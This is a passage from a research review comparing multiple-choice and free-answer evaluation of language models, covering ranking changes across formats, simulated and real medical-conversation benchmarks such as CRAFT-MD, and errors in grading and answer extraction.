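Reliability is the degree to which a test would give the same person the same score again, and it is often low for essays. If two tests have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, correcting for unreliability raises an observed correlation of 0.67 to 0.91. The corrected figure estimates the correlation between the abilities behind the scores, but schools rank students by the scores. At the observed correlation of 0.67, about 27% of student pairs switch order from one test to the other.

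Breuer and colleagues combined 102 studies and also found an average correlation of 0.67. They had removed correlations above 0.90 as outliers, which must have lowered the average. People scored 0.65 standard deviations higher overall when they were given answer options. The gap was 0.52 when both formats used the same question stems and 0.88 when the stems differed, so part of the apparent format effect comes from comparing different questions.

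Agreement between the formats also varies by subject. In a study of American high-school exams that the medical review describes, scores on the two formats correlated at 0.94 in algebra and biology, 0.83 in government and 0.74 in English. *On the equivalence of constructed-response and multiple-choice tests* (1977) tested 199 eighth-graders on the same items in three formats. It rejected the hypothesis that the formats were equivalent for verbal comprehension, but did not reject it for mathematics. Questions about conversations resemble verbal comprehension more than algebra.

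Written answers are not necessarily the better measure. In Schult and Sparfeldt's (2016) study of two large international school tests, PIRLS for reading and TIMSS for mathematics, multiple-choice and written items predicted students' school grades about equally well, with correlations near 0.5 for both.

### Why models may differ from people

The correlation between two formats depends on how widely the test-takers' abilities vary. Suppose each format adds its own random deviation to a test-taker's true ability, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Among students whose abilities have a standard deviation of 15 points, the correlation is 15² / (15² + 5²) = 0.90. Among leading models whose abilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, it is 5² / (5² + 5²) = 0.50. The formats disagree by the same number of points in both cases, which is enough to reorder the models but not most of the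 students. When an evaluator is choosing between the best few models, their abilities are usually close together, as in the second case.

Training can also separate the two skills more sharply in models than schooling does in people, because a developer can train a model on hundreds of thousands of multiple-choice questions without ever asking it to explain an answer. Some models also lose 40 points when a test labels its options "(A)" instead of "A.", which doesn't happen to students.

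Finally, Rodriguez drew on dozens of studies with many students in each, whereas studies of models often compare fewer than twenty models, several from the same developer. A correlation or ranking based on so few models can shift a lot if one of them is unusual.

### Exam questions

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues gave one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the same mathematics questions in both formats and compared, question by question, whether it picked the right option and whether its free answer was right. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model had picked the right option but written a wrong answer. The questions came from a 2024 paper by Ziyin Zhang and colleagues, who had turned mathematics and code questions into multiple choice.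 That early evidence had seemed to favor multiple choice, and the paper's title called such questions "efficient and robust" evaluators.

Models can keep the same ranking by total score despite such poor agreement on single questions, if the answer options turn a similar share of each model's wrong answers into right ones. Testing whether rankings hold requires comparing many models, and Chandak and colleagues compared 17.

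The researchers removed questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond that can't be answered without seeing the options, such as "Which of the following options is correct?", or that have several right answers. DeepSeek-V3 rated MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, and about 5,500 passed. Two of the researchers then checked a sample of 800 of these, balanced by subject, and kept 493. For GPQA Diamond, they checked all 198 questions and kept 126.

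On these questions, GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose in the ranking when they had to write their own answers. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, while WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA Diamond. Chandak and colleagues think the proprietary models rose because their developers optimize them for chat. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and developers publish little about how they train such models.

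The researchers used compact letter display to decide which moves were statistically significant. It gives each model one or more letters, and two models share a letter if their scores are too close to tell apart. A swap between two nearly tied models therefore doesn't count as a real change. But a model's move to a different group doesn't prove that any particular pair reversed. The model may have been level with another in one format and clearly behind it in the other, as happened with DeepSeek and Gemini in HopToM.

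With so few questions, it is hard to tell whether a reversal is real. At accuracies around 60%, two models have to differ by about 12 percentage points on 126 questions, or about 6 on 493, to exceed the usual 95% margin of error. Giving all models the same questions narrows these margins somewhat. The choice of grader is unlikely to explain the changes in ranking, because rankings based on three different matching models did not differ significantly.

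When Chandak and colleagues repeated the comparison on all the questions, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, though they hadn't on the filtered set. The researchers argue that unsuitable questions are just noise when the aim is to rank models. This holds only if the noise affects all models alike, and some models may be better than others at guessing the intended answer to a vague question. But filtering also removed many questions about law, psychology and history, so the filtered ranking mostly reflects science and mathematics.

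### Questions about pictures

Some changes in ranking come from details unrelated to the question. Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, tested seven models that answer questions about images. They kept every question and option the same across 48 layouts, which differed in the option labels (capital letters, small letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and in the punctuation after each label and between options. They also rotated the order of the options so that a preference for one position couldn't affect the results.

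On A-OKVQA, a general-knowledge dataset, changing the layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last to first and changed its accuracy by almost 50 points. Much of the instability came from how models split text into tokens, the chunks of characters they process. Some models treat "(A" as a single token, so the input never contains the separate "A" token that the model is supposed to output. Layouts with this problem lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by an average of 43 points. Gemma 3 always keeps the letter separate, and its accuracy varied least.

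Rosenthal and colleagues then removed the answer options from three datasets and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair. The third column shows the approximate share of pairs that switched order, calculated from τ.

| Dataset | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | 0.09 | 45% |
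| HRBench-4K | 0.52 | 24% |
| V\*Bench | 0.67 | 17% |

Two unrelated rankings of seven models would typically have a τ within about 0.3 of zero, so the multiple-choice ranking on A-OKVQA predicted the open-answer ranking hardly better than a random order would have. But A-OKVQA is also one of the datasets where the ranking varied most between layouts, so a different multiple-choice layout might have matched the open-answer ranking better. With only seven models, the differences between the three datasets could also be partly chance.

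Grading is another weak point. The open answers were graded by a model from the same family as some of the models being tested, and Rosenthal and colleagues didn't systematically check its grades. They also had the tested models answer immediately with a label, so reasoning models might be less sensitive to layout.

Rankings can also change on measures other than accuracy. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how closely three models' answers to questions about gender matched people's answers, and found that the ranking reversed between formats. Two unrelated rankings of three models would be exact opposites one time in six, so this result alone is weak evidence of a format effect.

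### Training on one format

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that can show whether practice at multiple choice is enough to change a ranking. They trained several versions of the same model, GLM4-9B. They selected 11,842 questions from six exam benchmarks and used models to rewrite each one as multiple choice, true or false, fill in the blank and an open question, with three wordings in each format. They trained on some questions and tested on others, counting a question as solved in a format if the model answered at least two of the three wordings correctly.

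| Training | Multiple choice | True or false | Fill in the blank | Open answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 62.6% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 63.5% | 22.6% | 26.6% |
| Random 30% of questions in all formats | 51.6% | 73.9% | 28.0% | 30.7% |
| Most format-sensitive 30% in all formats | 51.1% | 73.9% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| All questions in all formats | 52.7% | 77.5% | 32.5% | 34.2% |

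The version trained only on multiple choice scored highest on multiple choice, 5.5 points above the untrained model, and lowest on open answers, though only 0.03 points below the untrained model. The two versions trained on 30% of the questions in all formats had the same number of training examples as the multiple-choice version, so the amount of training doesn't explain why they did better on open answers.

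The best and worst trained versions are about 2 points apart on the multiple-choice test and almost 8 points apart on open answers. An evaluator who looked only at the multiple-choice scores would conclude that training on all formats had made almost no difference. The choice of format had more effect on whether the evaluator could see the benefit of this training than on the top few places on the multiple-choice test, where the leads are small.

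The gains from mixed training are unsurprising because the models were trained and tested on the same formats. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested them on BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks. Training on multiple choice alone again gave the best score on multiple-choice tasks (56.0%) and the worst on open ones (22.3%, compared with 23.4% with no training). The multiple-choice and open tasks contain different questions, so these results support the pattern only weakly.

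The experiment shows that training on multiple-choice questions can raise r, the share of failures that become correct answers when options are given, without improving f. If some developers do more of this training than others, a multiple-choice ranking will partly reflect that difference. But the experiment compares versions of one small model, so it doesn't show that the models that fell in Chandak and colleagues' ranking were trained too much on multiple-choice questions.

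Liu and colleagues also report that, of the questions the untrained model solved in at least one format, it solved only 16% in all four. That makes the model look more erratic than it probably is, because a model that only guessed would still solve about half the questions in true-or-false form and then fail them in the other formats.

### What seems to predict a changed ranking

| Study | Compared | Questions asked both ways | Order without options |
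|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* | 6 chatbots | 150 | Identical |
| *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* | 17 models | 493 and 126 | Several models moved significantly |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | 7 image models | Three datasets | About 17% to 45% of pairs switched |
| Liu and colleagues | 5 versions of one model | Test portion of 11,842 | First on multiple choice came last |

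Large differences in ability help keep a ranking stable. Rosenthal and colleagues' 48 layouts illustrate this, although all of them kept the answer options. On V\*Bench, GPT-5.2 mini averaged about 10 points more than GPT-5.2 nano and beat it in every layout. Qwen2.5-VL 32B averaged only 3 points more than the 7B version and lost to it in 7 of the 48. The news study had an unusually wide range of chatbots, including an old and small one, while Liu and colleagues' versions were within 6 points of one another on multiple choice. But a large lead can still reverse, as GPT-6 Sol's 21-point lead over Claude did in HopToM.

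Differences in how models respond to options are probably the more basic cause, because rankings can't change without them. Liu and colleagues created such a difference through training, and Rosenthal and colleagues found one in how models process labels. An evaluator can't easily predict such differences from the outside. The models whose rank changed in Chandak and colleagues' study were roughly divided between proprietary and open-weight, but this division rests on a handful of models from 2024 and 2025.

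Chance level doesn't explain why the ranking changed in some studies and not in others. The ranking held in the news study, where chance was 20%, and changed on MMLU-Pro, where chance was about 10%. But chance level does affect how easily luck can reorder models. With k options, blind guessing shrinks every lead to (1 − 1/k) of its size, so a 10-point lead becomes 9 points with ten options and 5 points with two. Sampling error doesn't shrink in proportion, so a two-option test needs roughly four times as many questions as a free-answer test to separate two models with the same confidence.

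If the evaluator compares both formats only on the questions that survive conversion, losing the others can't by itself change the ranking of models between formats, but it can make the result unrepresentative. The news questions mostly asked for one specific fact and needed little filtering. Questions about why someone said something, or what they should say next, are more like the ones Chandak and colleagues had to throw out.

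These conditions are only moderately supported. Apart from Liu and colleagues' training experiment, the evidence comes from comparing studies that differ in models, subjects and graders all at once, and none of the four studies used conversations. A better test would give several dozen models the same few thousand questions about dialogues in both formats. Researchers could then calculate how often a lead of 2, 5 or 10 points in one format holds in the other, and whether it holds less often when the two models come from different developers.

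## Simulated and real medical conversations

In most of the tests described so far, the model received all the relevant information in one piece of text, whereas doctors usually have to ask for it. A test of medical conversation can therefore measure whether a model asks good questions as well as whether it draws the right conclusion. Medical exams also provide thousands of written cases with reference answers and multiple-choice options. Researchers have turned these cases into conversations and run them with and without the options, which lets them separate the effect of having to converse from the effect of the answer format.

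### How CRAFT-MD works

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, introduced a method called CRAFT-MD. They collected 2,000 written cases with four possible answers each. Of these, 1,800 came from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 100 came from an online question bank on skin diseases. Three dermatologists wrote the last 100, so that models couldn't have seen them in training. Each test has five steps:

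1. A simulated patient, played by one model, receives the written case. Its instructions are to answer in one plain sentence, reveal no more than the question asks for and invent no symptoms.
2. The model under test plays the doctor. It asks one short question at a time about symptoms, medical history, medications and, if necessary, family history.
3. The conversation ends when the doctor model announces a diagnosis or stops asking questions.
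4. The researchers delete that last message and ask for the diagnosis again, either with the four options or without them.
5. For free answers, a grader model (GPT-4) compares the diagnosis with the reference answer.

In one case, a man in intensive care has a sudden blistering rash. The written version mentions his fevers and the blankets wrapped tightly around him, which fit the correct diagnosis, a heat rash called miliaria crystallina. In the conversation, the doctor model has to ask questions to get such details.

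Johri and colleagues ran every case five times, for 10,000 conversations per model. Dermatologists read 180 of the conversations and found that the simulated patient gave relevant and complete answers 94% of the time and used technical language in only 7% of conversations. The dermatologists' grades agreed with the grader model's 93% of the time.

The fourth step separates the two effects. Because the options appear only after the conversation, they can't influence which questions the model asks. Both versions also tell the model to answer briefly without explanation, so it can't benefit from reasoning at greater length when it sees options.

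### Interaction and answer format

The design forms a grid, with a written case or a conversation on one side and options or a free answer on the other. These are the results for GPT-4, in a version from November 2023:

| | Four options | Free answer | Effect of format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | 82.0% | 48.6% | −33.4 points |
| Conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% | −36.3 points |
| Effect of interaction | −19.3 points | −22.2 points | |

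GPT-4 scores 55.6 points lower when it diagnoses freely in conversation than when it answers multiple-choice exam questions. The conversation accounts for about 20 of those points, and the lack of answer options accounts for the rest.

Blind guessing accounts for some of the format effect. After the usual correction for chance, GPT-4's scores with options are 76.0% on written cases and 50.3% in conversation. With this correction, removing the options lowers scores by 24 to 27 points and moving to a conversation lowers them by 22 to 26, so the two effects are about equal. The correction may be slightly too large for conversations, because models sometimes refused to guess when they had gathered too little information, and Johri and colleagues marked these refusals wrong.

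The other three models also lost accuracy from both changes. Their order never reversed, but the gaps between them changed a lot. On written cases, Mistral 7B was 2 points behind GPT-3.5 with answer options and 15 points behind without them. In conversation, Mistral 7B was 11 points ahead of Llama 2 7B with options, but the two tied at 6.6% without them.

The answer format also affected whether a newer model looked like an improvement. From version 1 to version 2 of Mistral 7B, accuracy in conversation rose by 9.5 points with answer options and fell by 1.5 points without them. A developer who tested only with options would have thought the model had become much better at talking to patients.

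### Information that never came up

Conversation could lower accuracy because the model fails to obtain some facts, or because it has trouble combining facts from different turns. Johri and colleagues added two conditions that help separate these causes. In one, the model had to diagnose from the patient's first message alone. In the other, GPT-3.5 rewrote everything the patient had said as a single paragraph, like a written case.

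| What GPT-4 received | Four options | Free answer |
|---|---|---|
| The patient's first message | 52.0% | 13.3% |
| The whole conversation | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of what the patient said | 66.9% | 27.2% |
| The original written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |

Giving GPT-4 a summary with the same facts as the conversation raised its accuracy by only 4 points with answer options and by less than 1 point without them. Giving it the original case, which includes facts that never came up in the conversation, raised accuracy by another 15 to 21 points. So GPT-4 had little trouble following the dialogue, and its main problem was missing information.

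The first row shows how much options can make up for missing information. From an opening complaint alone, GPT-4 could rarely name the disease, but it could pick it out of four options more than half the time. Options also changed whether Mistral's questions seemed to help or hurt. Without options, Mistral did slightly better on the whole conversation than on the first message alone, but with options it did slightly worse.

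The model's questioning only partly explains the missing information. Dermatologists judged that GPT-4 had gathered the complete relevant history in 71% of the 45 conversations they read. But they didn't consider physical examination or laboratory results, which written cases often include and which the doctor model's instructions didn't mention.

Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, showed how much this can matter. They converted questions from a self-assessment bank for neurosurgeons and added a second simulated source, which the doctor model could ask for examination findings, laboratory results and scan reports. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the 218 questions that didn't depend on an image.

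| | Four options | Corrected for chance | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written case | 89.0% | 85.3% | 78.4% |
| Conversation with the patient only | 60.9% | 47.9% | 30.3% |
| Conversation with access to results | 67.4% | 56.5% | 61.8% |

Access to results doubled the free-answer score but added only 6.5 points when GPT-4o had answer options. The format gap in conversation shrank from about 31 points to under 6, less than blind guessing alone could produce. The 390 questions with images followed the same pattern at lower accuracy. GPT-4o most likely needed the options mainly when it lacked the findings that would have identified the disease. If so, the format gap measured in a conversation depends heavily on what the evaluator lets the model find out.

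Two features of the study complicate this interpretation. Sangwon and colleagues changed the prompts when they added the second source, so access to results may not explain the whole improvement. Conversations with options were also shorter, averaging 18.0 messages compared with 22.8 without them. GPT-4o apparently investigated less when it had options, which would have lowered its multiple-choice score. CRAFT-MD avoids this problem by showing the options only at the end of the conversation.

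The researchers also had ten neurosurgery residents work through some of the conversations. Without answer options, the residents diagnosed correctly 70% of the time, compared with 28% for GPT-4o, and they needed fewer turns. With options, they did about as well as the model. The results are suggestive, but the comparison used only eight different questions.

### The same contrasts on harder cases

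In August 2025, Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues posted a preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Model Diagnostic Performance on JAMA Clinical Challenges*, that applied the method to 815 cases from a medical journal. The journal's editors choose these cases for being difficult or unusual. Each case has four answer options, according to *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024). The doctor model could again request test results. The figures in parentheses are corrected for chance.

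| Model | Written case, options | Conversation, options | Conversation, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 79.8% (73%) | 69.1% (59%) | 31.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.5% (66%) | 51.3% (35%) | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.9% (61%) | 49.7% (33%) | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 69.0% (59%) | 34.0% (12%) | 9.3% |

Only the interaction changes between the first and second columns, and only the answer format changes between the second and third. After the correction, o1 lost 14 points from the switch to conversation and 27 from the removal of options, while DeepSeek's model lost 47 and less than 3. An evaluator who saw only the first and last columns would conclude that both models had trouble with realistic diagnosis, but would miss that the causes differed.

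DeepSeek's model is Llama 3 70B with additional training on the output of the company's reasoning model, R1. It scored within 2 points of the original Llama 3 on written cases but almost 16 points lower in conversations with answer options. The additional training may have made it worse at interviewing, or it may have had trouble with the conversation's strict format. Not all reasoning models have this weakness, since o1's accuracy dropped the least between written cases and conversations.

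The models ranked nearly the same in conversation with and without answer options. o1 came first and DeepSeek's model last both times, by wide margins, but GPT-4o led Llama 3 by 1.6 points with options and trailed it by 2.2 without them. This reversal is probably due to chance. The reported margins of error are small, but their size suggests that the researchers counted repeated runs of the same case as independent. With 815 independent cases, two free-answer scores near 20% would have to differ by about 4 points to exceed the usual margin of error.

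### When a rejected diagnosis may be acceptable

A written case can fit several diseases and still have only one correct answer among four options, because the other diseases that fit may not be listed. Without the options, the grader may reject a reasonable diagnosis just because the exam's author had another one in mind.

Johri and colleagues had a dermatologist identify the skin cases that pointed to a single most likely diagnosis. GPT-4's free-answer score on skin cases from the licensing exam rose from 55.2% to 65.0% when the test included only those cases. So ambiguous cases accounted for about 10 percentage points of its apparent failure.

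The dermatologists wrote their own cases so that each had one most likely diagnosis. Given the written versions of these cases, GPT-4 scored 86.1% with options, or 81.5% after correction for guessing, and 82.6% without them, so the options gave it no advantage beyond guessing. When GPT-4 had to interview the patient, it scored 80.0% with options and 57.8% without. This fits the neurosurgery results, where options also helped most when the model lacked information.

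But ambiguity doesn't explain every format gap. Mistral scored 76.8% on the same written cases with options and 29.9% without them. The scores have margins of error of roughly 7 to 9 points because there are only about 100 cases.

The grading rules can also mark acceptable answers wrong. CRAFT-MD counts "lymphoma" as correct when the reference answer is "Hodgkin's lymphoma", but not the reverse, since the case may not justify the more specific diagnosis. Johri and colleagues acknowledge that this rule may underestimate models. A model also gets zero if it names two possible diseases, although a doctor who couldn't yet distinguish them might sensibly name both and order a test.

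The dermatologists who checked the grader had to follow the same rule about subtypes. Their agreement with the grader shows that it applied the rules as intended, but not how often a rejected diagnosis would have been good enough. To find that out, an evaluator could ask doctors who haven't seen the reference whether each rejected answer fits the available facts and would lead to appropriate care.

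### Chatbots with members of the public

In CRAFT-MD, the model leads the conversation and the patient only answers. People who consult a chatbot at home usually lead the conversation themselves. They decide what to mention and, afterwards, what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of conversation with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

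Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and agreed on the right level of care for each. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario and answered two questions. The first was multiple choice and asked what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, with five options in all. The second asked them to name, in their own words, all the medical conditions relevant to their decision. Bean and colleagues counted an answer to the second question as correct if it included at least one condition from a list that four other doctors had compiled.

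Participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or were in a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. The researchers also gave the scenarios and questions directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone: right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone: relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

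People who used these models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. They chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, most of whom used search engines or health websites. They were also less likely to name a relevant condition, with the control group's odds of doing so 1.76 times as high.

Answer format can't explain these losses, because each question had the same format for the models and for the people. The models alone scored higher on the free-answer question than on the multiple-choice one. The free-answer question was easier to get right, since any one of several conditions counted as correct. This may also make the gap between models and people look larger, because a model that lists many conditions is more likely to include a correct one, and participants named only 1.33 on average.

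The table's last row shows where much of the information was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of the conversations, well below their scores when tested alone, partly because users had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 users began with incomplete information, and only 7 of them supplied more later. Users then failed to pass on about half of the correct suggestions. Models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions in users' final answers, 39% were correct, so users were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

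In one pair of conversations, two users described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in this scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. One user also said that the headache had started suddenly, an important warning sign, and GPT-4o told that user to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room. This difference between the messages makes the different answers understandable, although Bean and colleagues present them as inconsistency. A good doctor would still have asked the second user how the headache began.

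Bean and colleagues selected 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and found almost no relationship between a model's accuracy on these questions and how well its users did. In several cases, the model scored over 80% and its users under 20%. The lack of correlation is weaker evidence than these gaps because some conditions had very few exam questions, such as tinnitus, which had six.

These models date from 2024. Newer ones are better at medicine and may also be better at asking about missing symptoms, but the study gives little reason to assume that getting better at medicine makes a model better at asking.

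### What simulated patients distort

Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD's. The simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much more often than the real participants did. The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

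The simulated scores were weakly related to the real ones for the level of care and unrelated for the conditions. With ten scenarios per model, these estimates are imprecise, and a moderate relationship remains possible. Still, the simulation missed the main failure, that people often didn't benefit from the model's medical knowledge. GPT-4o can probably identify important symptoms and sound advice even when instructed to have no medical knowledge.

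Simulated patients can also make a model look worse than it is. If the doctor model asks about something the written case doesn't cover, the simulated patient either denies the symptom or replies that the information isn't available, whereas a real patient could often answer. Conversely, in 11% of the patient-only conversations in the neurosurgery study, the simulated patient talked even though the case suggested that the person couldn't communicate.

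CRAFT-MD's results are therefore probably a better guide to systems that interview patients than to chatbots that people consult on their own. Its comparison of answer formats is also more reliable than its absolute scores, because both formats follow the same kind of conversation. But if simulated patients disclose more than real ones, the model needs the answer options less, and the simulation will understate how much the options help.

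The participants in Bean and colleagues' study were also acting out a script, so they had no real symptoms to describe and no reason to be frightened. Someone in pain could tell the chatbot more about where it hurts than someone who has read one paragraph about it, but might be less patient with its questions.

### Clinical skills and newer models

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models communicate with patients as well as how they diagnose them. It is modeled on a practical exam in which medical students examined actors playing patients, and has 1,667 items from 44 cases, in four parts. The model writes the next question to ask, describes and justifies the physical examinations it would perform, explains its findings to the patient, and lists possible diagnoses with supporting evidence. In one case a man with chest pain asks, "Am I going to die?", and a grader model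 judges whether the reply is adequate and compassionate.

These tasks are closer to generated replies than CRAFT-MD's one-line diagnoses are, and the diagnosis part gives credit for several possible diseases. But the reference answers can be too narrow. A question to the patient scores a point only if it matches one in a prepared bank and doesn't repeat an earlier question, so a useful question that isn't in the bank could score zero. Yao and colleagues report that models score much lower on *MedQA-CS* than on multiple-choice medical exams, but the tasks differ, and a rubric score of 60 doesn't mean the same as 60% of answers correct.

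*AgentClinic*, another simulated clinic, lets models use tools during consultations. Converting MedQA problems to its step-by-step format can reduce accuracy to less than a tenth of the original, but Llama 3's results improved by up to 92% when it had a notebook that carried over between cases. Low scores in simulated conversations may therefore partly reflect the lack of tools that a deployed system would have.

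Among newer models, the top scorer also depends on the test. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarizes a study in which Gemini scored highest on licensing-exam questions (97.4%). On open-ended medical conversations, GPT led with 88.0%, ahead of Gemini at 79.3% and Claude at 77.0%. The two tests also differ in content and grading, so answer format may not explain the change in leader.

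A model can also do well on the final diagnosis and badly on the steps before it. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study in which researchers at Mass General Brigham gave 21 models 29 cases in stages. The models were accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at listing the diseases that might explain the symptoms, according to HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Poor questioning can't explain this weakness, because the researchers supplied the information at each stage.

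*Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) kept the answer options and changed only their presentation. A model first chose between the right answer and one wrong answer. Each later turn suggested another wrong answer, and the model could keep its choice or switch. It counted as correct only if it never switched to a wrong answer. On MedQA, the average accuracy of 17 models was 16.4 points lower in this format than when they saw all the options at once.

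Part of that drop may come from a lower chance level. With four options, a model that guesses anew in every turn gets all three choices right 12.5% of the time, compared with 25% for a single guess. For GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, the drop on cases from medical journals was only 2.3 points.

GPT-5.2 did much worse when Guo and colleagues removed the right answer, which made "none of the above" correct. Suggesting the wrong answers one at a time, instead of all together, lowered its accuracy on the journal cases by 29.5 points. Models that gave up "none of the above" often switched at nearly the same rate whether the suggestion was right or wrong. A patient who proposes one disease after another could therefore talk such a model into a wrong diagnosis, even if it would have rejected the same diseases in a list.

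## Errors in scoring free and multiple-choice answers

Some of the gap between formats may come from grading errors. A grader that rejects correct free answers makes the gap look larger than it is, and one that accepts wrong answers makes it look smaller. FANToM's embedding comparison could make either error. Multiple-choice scores can also contain errors, because the evaluator can misidentify which option the model chose.

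### Finding out which option a model chose

A language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators can use these probabilities to score a multiple-choice question without having the model write an answer. They can show it the lettered options, end the prompt with "The correct answer is", and take the letter with the highest probability. They can also compare the probabilities of the options' full texts. Alternatively, they can let the model write a reply and look for its choice there.

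*Beyond Probabilities* (Lyu, Wu and Aji, 2024) applied all three methods to the same questions. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 2 13B Chat. Belebele is a reading comprehension test.

| Test | Written reply | Letter probability | Option probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 47.0% | 48.5% | 53.2% |
| TruthfulQA | 50.9% | 46.1% | 28.6% |
| Belebele | 60.6% | 68.8% | 67.9% |

Written replies scored lowest on two of the tests and highest on the third, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into another. The scoring method could also change which of two models scored higher. On MMLU, Mistral 7B Instruct scored 7 points above Llama 2 7B Chat on written replies but 5 points below it on letter probabilities.

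The letter method is especially unreliable for chat models because they often start with a word such as "Sure" or refuse to answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) compared the model's most likely letter with the option it chose in its written answer. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the two differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions, although accuracy differed by only 6 points. Formatting examples could also bias the letter method. When the prompt for a set of opinion questions included an example ending in "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B Chat's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports that where the two methods disagree, written answers are less sensitive to changes in the question.

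Letter probabilities don't work for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, so the evaluator has to extract the choice from the text. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, compared two ways of doing this for eight small models. One was a set of search patterns such as "The answer is", followed by a letter. The other was xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. These are the average accuracies on a corrected version of MMLU:

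| Instruction to the model | Search patterns | xFinder |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in a fixed format | 57.7% | 58.0% |
| Reason step by step | 57.6% | 60.3% |

An evaluator using the search patterns would conclude that reasoning made no difference, while one using xFinder would see a gain of 2.3 points. The patterns found no answer in 8.2% of the step-by-step replies.

xFinder made mistakes of its own. In one reply, a model reasoned that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". Human readers marked such replies as having no valid answer, but xFinder usually accepted the final letter. That is defensible, since an exam would do the same. It is harder to defend xFinder's tendency to answer the question itself. Molfese and colleagues gave it replies that settled on no single option. With one such prompt on ARC, the larger version of xFinder still assigned an option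 67.6% of the time, and 82.3% of those options were correct. A model tested this way would get credit for what xFinder knew.

*An Evaluation of Classifiers for Mapping Generative LLM Responses to Answer Options* (2026) found that simple pattern matching beat small neural classifiers, so a more complex extractor isn't always better. All of these errors shrink when models follow a fixed format. When models did so, both of Molfese and colleagues' methods agreed with human readers almost perfectly. The models they tested had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones probably follow format instructions more reliably.

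How the evaluator presents the options matters more. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models in two ways. In one, the prompt listed the options with letters. In the other, the prompt left them out, and the evaluator compared the probabilities the model gave each option as a continuation. On the harder ARC science questions, average accuracy was 77.8% with letters and 41.5% without. On HellaSwag, which asks how a description of an everyday scene continues, it was 34.4% with letters and 70.8% without. For a given test, the same presentation was usually better across models, so the better choice depended more on the task than on the model.

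Next-utterance selection resembles HellaSwag more than a science exam, so asking for an option's letter may understate how well small models can do it. But comparing the options' probabilities instead gave low scores on ConvAI2 and MuTual. *Choices Speak Louder than Questions* (Cho et al., 2026) found that such scores depend on superficial features of the options. Cho et al. propose measuring how much the question changes each option's probability. In a conversation, this would keep a reply like "Sounds good!" from being chosen just because it is common.

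Lee and colleagues also trained a program to choose the better presentation for each question, and it raised scores considerably on some tests. Qwen3 0.6B went from about 53% to 81% on WinoGrande, which has two options per question. However, the program received the position of the correct answer, so it could have learned to use letters whenever the letter a model tends to pick was correct. These gains are therefore weak evidence that the models had hidden abilities.

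### Answer matching

Free answers need a grader that compares meanings. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak and colleagues tested this procedure:

1. Select questions that make sense without options and have only one correct answer.
2. Give the tested model the question alone and let it write an answer.
3. Give a second model, the matcher, the question, the written answer and a reference answer, which is the right option from the multiple-choice version.
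4. Have the matcher output 1 if the written answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't.

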